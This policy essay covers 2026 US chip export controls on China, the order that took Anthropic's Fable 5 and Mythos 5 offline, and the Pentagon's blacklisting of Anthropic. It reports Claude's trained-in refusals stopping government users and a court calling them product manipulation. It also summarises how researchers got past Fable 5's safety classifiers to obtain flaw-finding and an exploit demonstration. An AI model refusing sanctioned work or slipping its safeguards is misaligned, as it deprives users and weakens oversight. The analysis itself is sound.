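A Chinese company could also use American chips without importing any. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the Commerce Department blacklisted on 23 November 2026, made most of its money by renting out computing power, and Chinese customers could use its chips over the internet. *Nvidia* (Stuttaford, 2026) calls this a big loophole. US officials have also been investigating a more serious suspicion, that Megaspeed passed restricted chips to China, but they have not publicly proved it. *Nvidia Chips to China* (Lee, 2026) gives a timeline of the warnings that administration officials received and how they responded.

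Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, during the inquiry, after admitting a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship raises the question of whether Nvidia checked Megaspeed, a large customer, as carefully as it should have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had been aware of possible compliance failures and how senior they were. On 17 November Nvidia announced a permanent board committee on national security and export controls. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips there. The board's chair said the directors had no plans to bring Huang back.

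Nvidia had a commercial reason to make these changes. Its shares had fallen 22 per cent in nine trading days, according to a CNBC figure that EconoTimes repeated, and California's attorney general was investigating whether it had misled investors about chips reaching China. Loose compliance may have been profitable until it drew scrutiny, when it became very expensive. A large enough penalty and a high enough chance of discovery can therefore give a firm a commercial reason to comply with an export control.

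BIS had already told exporters on 31 May that they needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that also covers renting computing power. Unusually, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

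The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model. It also counts connected data centres together, so that a customer cannot easily divide a large job among several sites.

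The rule still has gaps. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, but a chip used to recommend videos can also train a language model. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies that file reports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge, so the rule does not settle whether those rentals broke the law. It also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, even though the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models in June.

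Renting chips is safer than selling them in one way, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer, as the developer of a closed model can, but nobody can switch off a chip already in China. However, renting let Chinese companies use newer chips than they could buy, and the owner might know little about what its customers were training. A policy aimed mainly at reducing catastrophic risk might allow rental under close supervision and restrict sales more tightly. On 20 November, Bessent defended nearly the opposite, saying that the government had curtailed remote access and needed no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips.

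### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programmers who use its chips write for its software platform, CUDA, and would have to rewrite much of their code to use another company's chips. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will rewrite it for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will then have the customers and income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Nvidia also says that revenue from China helps pay for research on the next generation of chips, so losing it could weaken the American lead.

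The part about software is plausible, and Chinese analysts agree with it. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the *Global Times* that CUDA's advantage will weaken once customers can run their models reliably on other chips. Chinese dependence on American chips would also let Washington threaten to cut off supply in a crisis. But that dependence helps only if Beijing allows it to last. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as domestic ones catch up. On that view, China would buy American chips only until it no longer needs them.

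Beijing's instruction to avoid the H200 supports that view, since the government rejected the dependence Nvidia was offering. Nvidia's defenders can answer that three years of controls taught China not to trust American suppliers. If they are right, selling freely might have worked in 2021, but resuming sales now cannot restore that trust. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, said of the controls in the *Global Times* that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Repeated policy changes give Chinese companies chips to use for now and a reason to replace them.

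The argument about research funding looks weaker at recent sales levels. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from Hopper products in China equalled about 4 per cent of its total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Unrestricted sales would be worth much more. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the applications would bring Nvidia and AMD about $100 billion. That would pay for research, but the sales would also give China the computing power that the research is supposed to keep ahead of.

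### The case for denial

Most American supporters of denying China chips talk about winning. Sullivan says that frontier AI will give strategic, military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender. Liza Tobin, a China specialist, told *The Wire China* that the H20 decision had given China the means to overcome its biggest constraint in the AI race. These are national-security arguments, and an American advantage does not by itself make a catastrophe less likely.

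Anthropic's argument is more directly about safety. In January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also argued that month that denying China the chips gives democracies extra time, which they can use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic's support for the three chip bills in September fits that position, but it also fits the company's commercial interest.

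The argument works only if denying China chips slows its developers, the delay lasts long enough to matter, and somebody uses that time to reduce the risk.

The evidence for a delay is fairly good. It includes the setbacks reported at Z.AI and feared at Moonshot, though defences against distillation partly explain those at Z.AI. Chen, whose employer and newspaper would have reason to play down the effect of the controls, thought that Chinese companies could keep running their current services for six to 12 months on the H20s and H200s they already had. He expected more trouble with training new flagship models, because that requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months.

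There is also fairly good evidence that denying China chips speeds up its own chip industry. In June 2026 Huawei and a unit of the state-owned operator China Mobile tested Huawei's chips on a live telecom network, using long inputs of the kind the H200 handles well. Chen said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already do much of the work of running trained models. Income from that work could help the two companies improve their training chips, which are harder to make. But China was trying to build its own chips before October 2022 and would have continued without the controls. The controls are responsible only for the additional speed, which nobody has measured well.

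The effects also come at different times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would add 100 units of computing power every year if it could buy freely. Under denial it adds only 50 in the first year, but its own factories grow faster, so each year it adds 20 more than the year before. Denial then reduces the computing power China adds for three years and increases it after that, and China's total catches up at the end of the sixth year, at 600 units. If the most dangerous AI arrives within three years, denial has helped. If it arrives in ten, selling would have left China with less computing power by then. AI has been improving so quickly that the next few years probably deserve more weight, which favours denial.

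### Effects on misuse and war

Slower progress in China would reduce the risk of some kinds of misuse for everyone. If China's open-weight models arrive later, software makers and health authorities elsewhere have more time to prepare. But a shortage of chips also encourages Chinese companies to publish their weights and to distil American models. On balance, the shortage probably still reduces the risk from misuse, but by less than the delay alone would.

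The effect on war is harder to judge, and it is the best reason to doubt that denying China chips makes the world safer. If Chinese companies depend on chips from Taiwan, a war that stopped the factories there would hurt China as well as the United States. Cutting China off reduces that harm to China and may convince its leaders that America intends to keep them permanently behind. They may then hurry their military AI projects or retaliate. China's commerce ministry said the November rule destabilised the chip supply chain, and Stuttaford warned that Beijing might respond by restricting rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. But selling the chips would give the Chinese military better tools, even if the licence allowed only civilian use, because an inspector can hardly tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing.

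So far, there are mostly just proposals for using the delay to improve safety. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits and not go past each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A larger lead over China would make it easier for American companies to accept such limits but would not oblige them to.

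Denying China the chips was probably safer than selling them, as Nvidia preferred, mainly because denial slows the spread of dangerous models during years of very fast progress. Denial would have been safer still if American companies had committed to using the extra time to make AI safer, but its advantage could disappear if it made a war over Taiwan even slightly more likely. Nvidia has a lasting incentive to sell because it earns money on every chip and would bear little of the harm from misuse. The defence and intelligence agencies have a lasting incentive to refuse, but they do not control the policy. The White House treated chips as something to trade, and the Commerce Department had exports to promote. The government also takes a percentage of the sales, which it would have to give up if it wanted denial to last.

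## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government applied export-control law, which it also uses to restrict shipments of chips, to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that customers used over the internet. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The company wanted to sell its newest models widely, while security officials wanted to keep the models' hacking abilities from foreign attackers. The shutdown probably did little to prevent a catastrophe, because weaker models could apparently do what had alarmed the officials. But the officials had good reason to want a check on such releases that did not depend on the seller.

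### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. A programme called Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and about 40 more American software companies that Anthropic added in consultation with security agencies.

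Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Officials reportedly had security concerns and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without hindering the government's own use of the model. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that compute "is not a constraint".

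The worry about computing power was more about who would be served first than about catastrophe. Civilian agencies wanted to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). The government was therefore competing for capacity as a customer while also being responsible for security.

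The security objection was better supported. The outsiders who had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on launch day kept using it regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Each new organisation given access has staff and contractors who might let in an outsider, but it can also use the model to repair its own software. Whether wider access helps depends largely on how well someone vets these organisations, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign companies that Anthropic cannot easily find out.

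Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The episode still damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The *Post* reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

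### A voluntary framework

President Trump was meanwhile preparing an executive order on frontier models. He was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back.

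*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and the developer and the government could choose those partners together. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide how much hacking ability made a model a "covered frontier model". The Treasury and the security agencies would set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed.

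The president added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models. The Commerce Department could still use its existing powers, which another clause preserved. A developer could reasonably have concluded that it needed no permission to release a model, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence.

### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. To make public access safe, Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous hacking. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of staff working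 on these safeguards in the month before launch.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past one of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

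Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Another source said the company had told the government about the coming release several times and nobody had objected. A source on the government's side said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a reconstruction of the calls, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards and argued that the bypass was much less serious than a general one.

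At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed online.

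### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one firm that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and require no public consultation. BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

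Both grounds raised difficulties. Four representatives from both parties asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation process that the act requires. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, complained that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China was keeping the best American models from Britain.

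It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Customers send text to a data centre and get text back, but never receive the model's weights or source code. Under the "deemed export" rule, US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. That rule could well cover a foreign employee who handles the weights. But BIS's advisory opinions suggested that serving ordinary customers was not an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

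Customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so the order could be defended on the ground that access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this defence weak. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers a controlled release.

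Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a better argument for the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Some answers, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify barring all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them. The legal dispute therefore depends partly on how serious Amazon's finding was.

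On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Lists of trusted partners

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for the first time, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

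OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that day but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limit a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Joining the 2 June framework was supposed to be voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. After the Anthropic order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House.

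Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company also offered earlier access for government testers, computing power for their research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

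### What Amazon's researchers found

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in several pieces of software that it had at first refused to review. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block a wide margin of probably harmless requests, so that a user who got past them would still be far from the most dangerous abilities. The company says the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within that margin.

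The company then gave the same tasks to other models, and several found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller and older models. If that is right, an attacker could have gotten everything the bypass provided from a free model.

Some independent experts also thought the danger was small. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped shape an international agreement on exports of such technology, read the report and described the work as ordinary defence. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it, fix it and test the fix. In a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. GeekWire reported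 that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, said the results were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but the government did not publish evidence of that when it issued the order.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion is valuable because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The 99 per cent figure covers one technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

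The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and these can far outnumber the malicious requests it stops. Suppose that 100 out of a million programming requests are malicious, and a classifier stops 99 of them. If it also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless requests, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every malicious one. Many of the people blocked would be trying to make their own software safer.

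### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was an emergency. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column of the table applies the criteria to the Amazon finding, based on public accounts.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
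|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it exposed one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Fairly low, since it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Low at first, higher after press coverage |

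A published scale would have given both sides a more useful subject for debate than whether Anthropic was serious. But the first criterion measures marginal risk, or how much a jailbreak adds to what other models can already do, so the score for the same behaviour falls as those models improve. If open-weight models learn to attack power grids, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a closed model will count as a small gain. The companies drafting the scale also have a conflict of interest, because they would use it and have products to sell. Government testers could reduce that conflict by scoring serious cases themselves.

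### The open letter and its critics

On 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the order. The letter had 76 signatures on the morning of 15 June, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and SC Media later counted 126. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it. They also asked the government to base any rules on scientific tests, make them through a democratic process, give firms time to fix problems, and restrict no more than necessary.

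Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself, because if the models were not uniquely good, defenders could use others and losing them would not be so dangerous. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Glasswing was exclusive. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Many signatories run or work for companies that sell security products, and some use such models in their daily work, so they had commercial as well as expert reasons to want Fable back.

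Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review published the day before the order, helps clarify the disagreement by separating finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that uses it. On an index of about 15 tests that mostly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5 improved modestly on Mythos Preview.

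The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. For comparison, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that programmers had already checked with several AI tools.

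The signatories were therefore roughly right about finding flaws but too dismissive about exploiting them. The administration had some basis for treating Anthropic's newest models differently from others, and good reason to worry about Mythos. But as far as the public evidence shows, Amazon's researchers had not unlocked the ability that set Mythos apart, so the government had a poor reason to act on 12 June.

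### Keeping attackers out and arming defenders

If a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards had given millions of users the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, attackers could have exploited flaws faster than many organisations could repair them. Anthropic had said before the order that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. According to the company, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

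Shutting off Mythos 5 was harder to justify. The model had fewer safeguards by design, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave nobody new access to Mythos 5. The suspected Chinese link was a reason to remove one company, which Anthropic says it had done, but the order took Mythos 5 away from every Glasswing partner, including American firms that protect essential services. The partners lost Anthropic's best tool but could still use its older models.

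The loss to everyone else was smaller than the open letter implied. Fable 5 refused security requests so often that it became a joke on launch day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. It passed many of these requests to Opus 4.8, which never went offline. But programmers lost a better model for writing and debugging code, and some of that work would have made software safer.

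Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer restrict such hacking abilities to people with good intentions. This claim is too strong if open-weight models are still several months behind, but the delay helps only if defenders have the best tools and attackers do not. Glasswing arranged this, at least when its members were properly vetted, and the order of 12 June suspended part of that arrangement.

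Export controls were also unusually easy to enforce against a whole model here, because people cannot download a closed model and its developer can cut off access. Anthropic stopped all access in less than five hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The encryption controls of the 1990s support that view, but the developer of a closed model is also a chokepoint. However, the order was nearly impossible to limit to the people it was aimed at.

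### Interested witnesses

Every party that described the danger had something to gain or lose. Anthropic had recently been valued at $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. In April it had reason to emphasise how powerful Mythos was, because warning about the model's power also advertised it, and in June to emphasise how harmless the bypass was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, remarked that if a firm keeps calling its product a munition, the government will eventually agree (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's two positions are consistent, because a dangerous model can have good safeguards, but both served its commercial interest.

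Anthropic's account also changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described a technique that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. On 30 June the company added that the model had produced code demonstrating an exploit in one case. Moussouris's description shows that the researchers had also planted new flaws in some of the code. Anthropic had only hours to write the first statement, and its later tests suggest that the omission did not change the result. Still, the first statement made the finding seem milder than it was. Even Moussouris, the best-informed outside critic of the order, received the report from Anthropic.

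Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold access to its models, so a shutdown would hurt Amazon's business. But Amazon also makes its own AI models and could gain if Anthropic lost customers, and it has a reputation for security to protect with the governments and companies that use its data centres. Sabotage is an unlikely explanation for the warning because Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it so much to lose. Jassy may not have expected the order. The motives of the other companies that called officials are harder to assess because nobody has publicly named them, and some may have been competitors with no stake in Anthropic.

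The government wasn't neutral either. The NSA had wanted controls before the jailbreak, and the administration had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports export controls on some frontier models, questioned whether security was the real motive. Officials were asking the public to trust a secret judgement about a company that several of them openly disliked, though none of this shows that they invented the danger.

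### An emergency power without rules

Officials do not need to be certain of a danger before they act, and waiting for proof would sometimes mean acting too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week shutdown costs $5 billion in lost work and delayed repairs, and that a complete failure of the safeguards would cause $500 billion of damage in that time. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above 1 in 100.

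But officials could have learned a lot quickly by trying the same tasks on older models. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had found other public models could identify the flaws. If officials did not trust that test, CAISI could have repeated it while Anthropic restricted the one kind of request at issue. If the older models had done just as well, the chance that the bypass had made a disaster possible would have fallen sharply. The order covered both models for 18 days, which was a lot of disruption to get a better classifier.

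The order may also have discouraged people from reporting problems. Developers need outsiders to look for jailbreaks and describe them frankly, as Amazon's researchers did. If reporting a modest flaw can lead to the shutdown of a product worth billions, a partner that has invested in it has a reason to look less hard or keep its findings private. Anthropic has since opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks in Fable 5. It has also promised to tell the government about significant ones, which is harder to do if each report risks another shutdown.

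A government that can withdraw a model without stating its reasons could also use that power to punish critics or favour friends, which could raise the risk that a small group seizes power. The approved list of 26 June let officials decide which companies could defend themselves with the strongest tool available. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If Europe did so, it could add competitors to an AI race, though a government's power to stop dangerous models could also help slow that race.

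Having no emergency power would be worse in some cases. Anthropic alone would have decided whether its product was safe, shortly before selling shares to investors who wanted it on the market. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside tests showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Congress could let officials act within hours but make each order lapse after a few days unless they showed their evidence to a court. The judges who first ruled for Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case objected to a licensing system without a firm deadline or judicial review, and Lutnick's order had much the same faults.

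Keeping the models available while repairing the safeguard, as Anthropic preferred, would probably have been slightly safer than shutting them down, because defenders would have kept Mythos 5 and attackers would have gained little they did not already have. Anthropic's preference was the safer one partly by luck, since the company would have had the same commercial reason to play down a bypass that did unlock Mythos's abilities. Security agencies have a more lasting reason to test such models before release and to stop a dangerous one, because they are held responsible for attacks on the country and earn nothing from sales. They were right to want an outside check, but the check on 12 June came after the release, in response to a chance remark on a phone call, and from an administration already feuding with the company.

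## Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude

Three months before the export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for the opposite reason, because it wanted to use the company's models more widely than Anthropic allowed. The Pentagon demanded every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's limits were probably safer than the Pentagon's demand, but they covered only part of the catastrophic danger, and the company has little commercial reason to keep them.

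### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

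That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", then gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national defence needs.

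Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. According to a March court order, posted online as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, the bans meant, for example, that the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and that a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

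On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws with similar but not identical definitions, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

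| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
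| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation 2-1 on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, and she blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

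The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the Pentagon had better grounds for its fear. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the undisputed fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon was therefore unsure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

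Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how Katsas answered Anthropic's statement that it had no remote kill switch. He replied that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, and that it could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". He reasoned that a company that shapes a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny its function, which section 4713 covers. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

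This reasoning is stronger than the facts offered to support it. One set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national-security customers, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The foreign operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to press reports in the court record. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in it, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Tests cannot reveal every refusal, however, and Rao reasonably called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Her description applies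 equally to the models the Pentagon would buy instead.

The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that officials acted only when the company rejected the contract term.

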